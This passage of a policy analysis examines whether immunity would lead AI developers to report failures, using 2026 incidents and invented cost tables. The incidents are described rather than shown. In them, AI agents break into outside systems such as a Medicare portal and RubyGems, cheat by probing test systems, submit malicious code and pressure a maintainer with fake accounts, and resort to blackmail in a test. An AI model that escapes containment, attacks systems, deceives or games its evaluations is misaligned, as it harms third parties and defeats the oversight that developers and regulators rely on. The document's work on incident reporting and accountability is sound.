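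OpenAI apologized for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry the following week that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

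If OpenAI's explanation is right, a deadline would have helped more than immunity. The EPA's policy for polluters gives a company 21 days from discovery to report a violation, which would have run out by September 2. Fear of the consequences may also have contributed, though a company has little reason to admit that. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach.

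It's also unclear how serious the breach was. Albanese said the model "didn't accept no for an answer". But according to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Record's analysis of old versions of the portal suggests that any visitor may have been able to query its statistics. Neither the government nor OpenAI had released the agent's logs, so outsiders couldn't check either account.

### Four months of silence about RubyGems

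RubyGems handled an attack in May without learning who was behind it. Its security team announced on May 12 that it had paused new sign-ups because of hundreds of malicious packages. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 malicious packages for the whole month.

Outside researchers linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI on September 11. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, analyzed the packages, which anyone could download. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, summarizes the evidence. Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address. They also sought the same kinds of files, by similar means, as agents that had been leaving material on disused wikis. OpenAI had already confirmed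 that those agents were its own. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but without OpenAI's records the researchers couldn't tell, for example, whether the agents had stolen users' access keys.

The researchers reported that OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison writes that OpenAI may either have still been unable to find the attack in its own logs or have known about it and chosen not to tell. The Australian case suggests a third possibility, that OpenAI had found the attack but was still investigating it. Immunity would address only a deliberate decision to stay silent. A company that can't find its own failures needs better logs and monitoring, and one that wants to finish investigating needs a deadline.

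OpenAI sent the Medicare email within about a week of the researchers' report on the wikis, when outsiders were getting better at tracing its agents. The higher chance of discovery may have made OpenAI more willing to disclose, but it had been reviewing past runs for weeks and may have been about to send the email anyway.

### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test by an outside lab. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and confirmed the break-ins only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google may have told the three companies sooner. Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, which CNN reported in August.

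Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models, all during cybersecurity tests. The first announcement came nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to look for the same problem, as GTE's report to the EPA about its batteries seems to have prompted other telecommunications companies to check theirs.

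Fischer and Presta call Anthropic's report on these incidents, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, comprehensive. In it, Anthropic admitted that a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Although it could have blamed only the error, Anthropic also judged that the models had behaved badly, because they dismissed evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

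A fifth incident came from a test in July by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its investigation in October and said that no harm had resulted. It also reported that when it replayed the test and told the model that its target was a real person uninvolved in the exercise, the model attacked just as often. Anthropic published its own assessment that month and called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic might have been equally frank about a private test, but in this case a government body already knew about the behavior.

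The visa applications are better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to report its own failures. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself reported them to the government, although the State Department hadn't processed any of them and said its systems were never compromised. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company would have reported a breach like OpenAI's "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic roughly met that standard once it detected the false police tip, but detection took about two months.

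### Outside investigators and the EU's verdict

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, examine the Hugging Face breach, and they published their own report on the same day as the company's. They investigated how the models had behaved, not the decisions of OpenAI's staff, such as letting the test continue in June. A company has more to lose from an independent account of its staff's decisions. GovAI concluded that the year's voluntary investigations identified concrete lessons but left important questions open because of their limited scope.

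OpenAI also worked with the security company CrowdStrike, which it describes as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". In the United States, hiring investigators through lawyers can sometimes prevent plaintiffs from obtaining their findings. Large companies may therefore already have some of the protection that a use-protection rule would provide, at least for their internal analysis.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face breach, although it is debatable whether the law required this. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. This is the only known case in 2026 of a regulator assessing a developer's candor. OpenAI had published one of the year's most detailed technical reports, but a regulator may need different information than engineers do, such as who knew about the warnings and when.

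Other developers might see this as a reason not to volunteer information. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that, as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. That is a good argument for a safe harbor, but the Hugging Face case supports it only weakly, because the breach was already public and would probably have attracted the AI Office's attention whatever OpenAI had sent.

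### Threat reports and system cards

Developers disclose misuse mainly through threat reports, which describe hackers, fraudsters and propagandists caught using their models. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. These reports are easier to publish than an account of a model's breakout, because the main wrongdoer is somebody else and the developer usually stops them. The developer chooses which cases to include, and it can't include misuse it never noticed. A long threat report could therefore reflect either serious misuse or good detection.

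Unexpected test results usually appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Developers can be frank in these cards. In its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that the model had resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. But developers generally pick the tests and decide how much detail to give, and they normally publish a card only when they release a model.

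That leaves out models that stay inside the company. An internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and without the breach the public might never have heard of it. OpenAI published a good deal about its tests afterwards. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat by probing the test system had become more common during the model's training.

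OpenAI identified that trend only when it went back through the records with better monitoring tools. Even a developer determined to publish every surprising result would have missed it at the time. Outside evaluators can catch some of what developers miss. Arnold and Llerena point out that, a few months before the breach, METR had reported that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

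### The failures missing from the record

Most of the known incidents left evidence that people outside the developer could access. The RubyGems packages were public, and Hugging Face's own logs recorded more than 17,000 attack events. When a model does something alarming in a sealed test, only the developer has the evidence. Such failures could be far more common than breakouts and still not appear in any list of incidents.

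The number of known incidents is also a poor way to compare developers. OpenAI had several in 2026, but it searched through billions of runs and planned to extend its review back to November 2025. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no unauthorized access to government websites, which is reassuring only to the extent that its search was as thorough as OpenAI's. A developer with no known incidents may have avoided them through care or luck, or may not have disclosed them.

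Comparing developers' disclosures with outsiders' discoveries, as researchers do with shipping databases, wouldn't yet give a reliable estimate of the share of failures that developers disclose. The two lists aren't independent, because the discovery at Hugging Face led OpenAI to look for the Medicare breach. Outsiders also tend to find the incidents that leave public traces, and developers may disclose those first because they expect somebody to find them.

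The year 2026 is also an imperfect baseline. In October, the White House began demanding that companies report rogue behavior, shortly after OpenAI promised Australia faster notification. If developers disclose more in 2027, part of the increase could come from that pressure and from the searches they began in 2026, even if federal agencies have waived nothing by then.

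## What the evidence predicts for AI misuse, control failures and evaluation surprises

Thousands of nurses, seafarers and train crews can report a wrong dose, near miss or damaged switch. Only about five companies develop the most advanced AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). These companies compete with each other, often fail in new ways, and hold most of the evidence themselves. Because of these differences, some findings from other industries are a poor guide to AI, but several important ones should still apply.

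### How AI differs from hospitals, ships and railways

Because there are so few AI developers, confidentiality protects each of them less and candor matters more. NASA has received more than 2 million aviation reports, so if one pilot leaves out a detail, another pilot's report of a similar event may include it. If only one AI developer has seen a particular failure, nobody else can fill the gaps in its report.

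AI failures are also harder to define than a grounding or a broken leg. The EU's AI Act, for example, counts serious harm to property as a serious incident, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so a break-in that affects only data might not count.

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents for deciding who is liable when an AI agent goes rogue. Fischer and Presta add that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorized access, which is hard to show if an agent acted on its own. Regulatory immunity may therefore spare an American developer a penalty it was unlikely to face anyway. Polluters had more to gain from the EPA's policy, under which GTE avoided $2.38 million.

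Accidents in other industries often leave traces that several people can find. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine American industries and cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Hospitals captured 14% of harm events in the 2012 federal review. An AI failure that stays inside the developer's network may be even harder to discover, because only the developer's staff can read the logs.

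*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach to this problem as trusting companies to disclose evidence while empowering the government to verify it. So far, that power is weak. According to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 does not authorize the state's Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

### Findings that should apply to AI

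Companies and workers report more failures when they expect somebody to discover them. Companies were more likely to disclose violations to the EPA after an inspection, and pilots reported more of the errors that computers could detect. This pattern is the safest basis for predicting what AI developers will do.

Good evidence also shows what companies choose to disclose. Missing reports and records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's policy. Hospitals appear to have recoded infections that would have cost them money, and British rail contractors hid injuries that might have lost them work. AI developers compete for customers too, so they have similar reasons to keep their reported failure counts low.

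People also can't report failures they haven't recognized, and immunity does little to change that. Hospital administrators thought staff hadn't recognized most of the harm they didn't report. The problem is probably worse in AI because the failures are less familiar.

Findings about immunity from discipline apply less easily to companies than to individual employees. Pilots reported far fewer near collisions after the FAA withdrew its promise of immunity, but those pilots were individuals who feared losing their licenses. Their behavior helps predict whether an engineer will tell a manager about a failure, but not whether the company will tell the government.

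Lawsuits against the University of Michigan's hospitals fell after they began disclosing mistakes, but the hospitals also offered compensation, so their experience is only partly relevant to AI developers. A developer that admits a break-in without offering compensation might be sued more often.

### What each type of failure costs to report

The result of the earlier cost comparison depends on the type of failure. All figures in the table below are invented. The table lists control failures that reach another organization's systems separately from those that stay inside the developer's network, because outsiders are much more likely to notice the first kind.

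| | Misuse | Control failure that reaches outsiders | Contained control failure | Evaluation surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Lawsuits | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lost reputation | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Correction | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of discovery if the developer stays silent | 40% | 60% | 10% | 5% |
| **Expected cost of silence** | 20 | 30 | 3 | 1.5 |
| The same, with a concealment penalty of 30 | 32 | 48 | 6 | 3 |
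| **Cost of reporting** with regulatory immunity | 45 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| With civil protection as well | 15 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| With confidentiality as well | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

With regulatory immunity alone, a developer that cares only about cost stays silent in all four cases. Adding the concealment penalty leads it to report only control failures that reach outsiders. Adding civil protection leads it to report those failures and misuse. Even with all three protections and the penalty, it still doesn't report contained control failures or evaluation surprises.

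Real developers' costs will vary around these figures, so immunity would still persuade some of them to report. The next table lists predictions for the overall effect of a simple safe harbor, in which American agencies waive their own penalties for a developer that reports and repairs a failure. Victims can still sue, and the safe harbor adds no new duties or penalties. "Medium" confidence means evidence about companies supports the prediction, and "low" means it rests mainly on theory or on evidence about individuals.

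| | Number of reports | Seriousness | Candor | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Little change | Mostly attacks the developer stopped | Good on the attacker, poor on failed safeguards | Low | Surveys of doctors who feared lawsuits |
| Control failure that reaches outsiders | Modest increase | Some serious cases | Good on technical causes, poor on ignored warnings | Medium | Short and Toffel's study of inspections and disclosure |
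| Contained control failure | Small increase | Mostly minor | Short reports with few causes | Medium | Pfaff and Sanchirico's study of disclosures to the EPA |
| Evaluation surprise | Almost no change | Mostly results the developer would have published anyway | Little change | Medium | Short and Toffel again, since outsiders rarely discover test results |

### Misuse

Suppose a hacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital notices the attack, and police later find a laptop containing the hacker's conversations with the model. The developer's part in the attack may then become public. But if the police never catch the hacker, the hospital may not learn which model helped.

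If the developer reports the misuse, it may have to admit that its safeguards failed for weeks. The hospital's lawyers could use that admission in a lawsuit, and regulatory immunity wouldn't protect the developer from one. Nearly 20% of American physicians in one survey said they had not fully disclosed a mistake in the previous year because they feared a malpractice case.

Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. This uncertainty could make developers even more cautious about reporting, because none will want its own report used as evidence in the case that settles the question.

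Developers may overestimate the legal risk of disclosure. Only 5% of the events in the Massachusetts disclosure program led to claims or lawsuits, although those hospitals had a process for compensating patients. Developers also have a commercial reason to report misuse they stopped, and they already do so in threat reports. Immunity would probably add few reports of cases in which safeguards failed.

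### Control failures

A control failure that reaches another company's server leaves evidence that the developer doesn't control. Immunity is most likely to work here, because the developer already faces a real chance of discovery. The victim may still not know whose agent was responsible. RubyGems didn't know for four months. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to attribute agents to their developers. If that raised the chance of discovery in the example from 60% to 90%, the expected loss from silence would be 45, and regulatory immunity alone would make reporting worthwhile.

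OpenAI's reports to the EU fit this pattern. The company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public, but the Institute for Law & AI says OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems attack. This is weak evidence of deliberate silence, because OpenAI may not have known about the attack or may have thought the law didn't cover it.

Reports of these failures will probably be frank about technical causes and more guarded about what managers knew. OpenAI disclosed the warnings it had missed before the Hugging Face break-in, but only after the break-in had become public and outside investigators were examining its models' behavior.

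A contained failure harms no one outside the developer, so protection from lawsuits gives the developer no added reason to report it. Damage to its reputation and the cost of the repair can still discourage reporting. But if the developer planned to make the repair anyway, reporting does not add that cost. Strict confidentiality combined with regulatory immunity would then leave the developer with little reason not to report.

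The American shipping program SafeMTS obtained thousands of near-miss records roughly this way, without asking companies to prove they had fixed anything. AI developers might report contained failures on the same terms if they trusted the agency to keep their names secret. Their reports would help researchers find patterns but, as with SafeMTS, wouldn't let a regulator check repairs.

A single reporting system may not be able to serve both learning and accountability. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both, because the two goals often require opposite designs. Governments could instead set up a confidential channel for minor, contained failures and a separate safe harbor for serious ones that includes checks on repairs.

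Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose another incentive. Developers would receive safety information from the others only if they contributed their own. A developer behind its rivals might gain a lot, since it could learn about failures before its own models become capable of them. The leading developer would learn less from the others and have more to reveal.

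The number of contained failures could also overwhelm a regulator. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways evaluators would consider problematic. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, self-reporting stops saving money if each report costs too much to process. An agency would need to accept reports of minor failures in batches and require full reports only for more serious ones.

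### Evaluation surprises

When a test reveals an unexpected capability, nobody outside the company has been harmed and there may be nothing for an outsider to find. The prediction that immunity will do little would hold even if the chance of discovery were well above the 5% in the table, because with regulatory immunity and a concealment penalty of 30, reporting becomes worthwhile only when that chance reaches 42%.

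The developer can also avoid a bad result by not running the test. Suppose a test costs 2 to run and has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous capability. Reporting that capability costs 25 under regulatory immunity. An honest developer that runs the test therefore has an expected cost of 7. If it skips the test, its expected cost is only 0.3, because outsiders would rarely discover the capability.

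Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to skip risk assessments or do them badly if it has to report only what they reveal and no law sets a minimum standard for them. SB 53 has this weakness because it lets the largest developers decide which internal-use assessments to conduct and then summarize for the state.

Developers have other reasons to test. Customers want to know what a model can do, and a developer doesn't want to learn from the news that its model can help build a weapon. Anthropic reported that Claude attempted blackmail in a fictional scenario, without any promise of immunity. The prediction that developers would test less is therefore less certain than the prediction that immunity alone would add few reports. The prediction about testing rests on Pfaff and Sanchirico's theory and on cases such as the Coors brewery, which the state tried to fine for emissions that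 Coors itself had discovered.

Confidentiality might encourage testing even if it doesn't encourage reporting. That may be why Stafford found fewer violations in US states that kept companies' environmental audits out of court, even though Short and Toffel found no evidence of more disclosure there. AI developers could likewise find and fix problems without reporting them, which would make their models safer but leave the government and other developers uninformed.

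### How the terms of a safe harbor change the prediction

Civil protection greatly increases reporting of misuse and of control failures that reach outsiders, but has no effect on reporting of failures without victims. The extra reports therefore come only where someone would lose the right to sue. A narrower rule could keep compensation for actual damage but limit punitive damages and other costs for a developer that reports promptly. If this rule halved the 20 that the developer expects to lose in lawsuits over a break-in, reporting under regulatory immunity would cost 30, the same as silence.

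A duty to test matters most for evaluation surprises. An inspector can easily see whether a developer ran a required test, so the penalty for skipping it can be small. If inspectors catch 80% of skipped tests, a penalty of about 8.4 makes the honest developer in the example run the test. Without such a duty, the government would have to rely on penalties for hiding bad results, and the penalty would have to be 470 to make reporting under regulatory immunity worthwhile.

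But a developer could run the test and still hide the result. The duty would work better if an outside evaluator ran the most important tests or received the results automatically. The safe harbor would then have to cover what those tests found, unlike the EPA's policy, which excludes violations found through required monitoring.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends a similar duty for control failures, which would require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Developers would then gain less by leaving logs unread. The duty could also have a larger effect than immunity on the AI failures of 2026, because developers took weeks or months to notice several of them.

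#### Deadlines and verified repairs

A deadline would speed up reports of known failures. OpenAI, for example, took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Arnold and Llerena suggest that if a full report would interfere with the incident response, developers could send a simple notice and provide the details later. The first notice would be less complete, which is another reason for the safe harbor to protect later corrections.

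Deadlines do little to get a contained failure reported if nobody outside the developer can tell when it discovered the failure. The federal guide to AI incidents, as Hoefer explains, calls for tamper-resistant logs. These would help an auditor establish the date of discovery and make it harder for the developer to change its account afterward.

Requiring a verified repair would probably reduce the number of reports but make them more useful. The requirement works best for control failures with an obvious cause, such as an open internet connection, because an inspector can check that the connection is closed. Repairs after an evaluation surprise are harder to verify. A developer might train the model to pass the test that exposed the problem without removing the underlying ability, so the inspector would need new tests that the developer hadn't seen.

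In the example, the repair is also the largest cost of reporting an evaluation surprise. A regulator could reduce that cost by granting provisional immunity once the developer has restricted access to the model, and then making it permanent after the new tests. The developer could then report early without promising a repair that nobody yet knows how to make.

#### Reckless conduct

If recklessness cancels immunity, a developer has a strong reason to leave earlier warnings out of its report, even though they are often the most important facts in it. OpenAI's account of the alerts it received before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, is the kind of evidence a prosecutor would want. Yet most people would object to immunity for a developer that knew its test network was unsafe and carried on testing.

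Railroad employees also sent fewer or vaguer reports after unclear exclusions left colleagues without protection they had counted on. An AI safe harbor could reduce this risk by listing specific acts that count as reckless, such as restarting a test without fixing a known hole. It could also let prosecutors prove recklessness with logs and messages but not with the report itself. Excluding reckless conduct would still make some of the worst cases less likely to be reported, but without the exclusion, developers could take serious risks with little legal penalty.

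#### Penalties and promises

A concealment penalty works best when outsiders have a fair chance of discovering the failure. For the contained failure in the example, the penalty would have to be 170 to make reporting under regulatory immunity worthwhile. The White House demanded in October that companies report incidents, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

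Increasing the chance of discovery would be more practical than imposing such a large penalty. The Institute for Law & AI wants California to be able to compel records and testimony, and wants developers to preserve evidence of incidents for five years. If these measures raised the chance of discovering the contained failure from 10% to 40%, a penalty of 30 would be more than enough.

A refundable deposit could make the penalty easier to collect. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* describes a voluntary scheme in which developers would pay money upfront and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. The government wouldn't have to win a large fine in court, but it would still need a way to detect hidden failures.

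The EU could offer a milder form of immunity without changing its law. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the AI Office treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than punishing them. A provider that hid one failure would then risk losing this treatment for all its other failures. The protection could be valuable because the EU's maximum fines are large, but companies might doubt it after the AI Office opened an investigation into OpenAI's report on Hugging Face.

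American developers also have reason to doubt how long any promise will last. In October, the White House task force warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification. By mid-November, it was advising agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's news page. Workers at a freight railroad were slow to trust a similar promise because their employer had dropped earlier safety programs after a year. A statute that protected reports permanently would probably encourage more disclosure than temporary guidance.

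### Protecting engineers who report

The rail evidence is most useful for predicting what engineers will report to their managers. An engineer who left a test network connected to the internet may fear dismissal, as a train driver who damaged a switch does. An AI company could promise not to discipline staff for honest mistakes that they report quickly. This wouldn't require a new law, and the company would probably learn of more failures, but the promise wouldn't oblige it to tell the government about them.

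Some companies may also need clearer procedures, because immunity won't much help an engineer who doesn't know what to report or to whom. OpenAI has formal incident response plans that include AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The same survey found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, though the company may have had an unpublished one.

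Legal protection for engineers who report a failure outside the company can also change whether the company reports it. Suppose five engineers know about a contained failure, and each has a 2% chance of telling the government. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is about 10%. If stronger protection raises each engineer's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one tells rises to 41%. With a concealment penalty of 30, the company would then lose 24.6 by staying silent, more than the 20 it would lose by reporting under regulatory immunity. For an evaluation surprise, it would lose almost as much by staying silent as by reporting.

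Engineers on the same team talk to each other and may share a loyalty to the company, so the real increase could be smaller. But their skills are in demand, which makes losing a job less frightening for them than for the temporary railway workers who hid injuries in Britain. SB 53 gives whistleblowers special protection, although the Institute for Law & AI cautions that California law protects only certain disclosures and tells engineers to consult a lawyer first.

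The institute also recommends that companies have a member of their technical staff validate each incident report before it goes to the state. This could make reports more candid, because an engineer who worked on the test knows which details are missing. A company could still choose a compliant engineer or pressure an honest one. The safeguard would work better if the engineer could attach a dissenting note and the law protected anyone who did so.

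A safe harbor should cover employees as well as the company. Otherwise, as under the Coast Guard's policy for ships, a manager who ignored a warning would have a personal reason to oppose a report. Their protection should have the same exclusion for reckless conduct, or it would remove the personal risk that discourages managers from ignoring warnings.

### Would immunity mainly shield developers?

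One argument against immunity is that it waives penalties for failures that developers would disclose anyway. Suppose 20 of a developer's control failures reach outsiders each year, and the developer reports 12 of them without immunity. If immunity raises this to 16 and the penalty for each reported failure is 10, the government gives up 120 in penalties on the 12 reports it would have received anyway, or 30 for each of the four additional reports. Contained failures and evaluation surprises still stay secret.

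Companies would also influence the terms. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444. The bill would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", such as an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, if they publish safety reports and haven't acted intentionally or recklessly. The EPA's policy, by contrast, excludes violations that cause serious harm. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that was careless but not reckless could contribute to a disaster and leave the victims without compensation.

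The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbor, would give force to developers' other obligations. An article from the Institute for Law & AI argues that lawsuits have another advantage because damages depend on the harm that actually occurs, so governments don't have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is. It also argues that companies find it harder to capture courts than regulators, which depend on the industry for expertise.

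The best argument for immunity is that lawsuits can't deter a developer from hiding a failure that has no victim. Nobody can sue over an alarming test result in a private file, and regulators can't fine a company if they never hear that its model escaped containment. The government would give up very little by waiving penalties for such failures, because it would hardly ever have collected them, and it might receive a report that it couldn't have obtained any other way.

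A single report can also be worth more than the penalty waived to obtain it. After GTE's disclosure, ten other telecommunications companies reached agreements with the EPA over their own violations. Suppose a report of an open connection leads one other developer to find the same hole, which would have done 40 of damage and costs 5 to close. That saves 35, which is more than the 30 in penalties the government gave up for each additional report.

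This reply justifies limited regulatory immunity, but not immunity from lawsuits. It also assumes that developers would report failures they could otherwise hide, and the cost comparison suggests that most wouldn't do so for immunity alone. The reply is much stronger if the safe harbor comes with required tests, preserved logs and protection for engineers. Those measures, more than immunity, would bring failures to light. Immunity would then mainly affect whether the developer gives a full account early or waits for somebody else to expose the failure.
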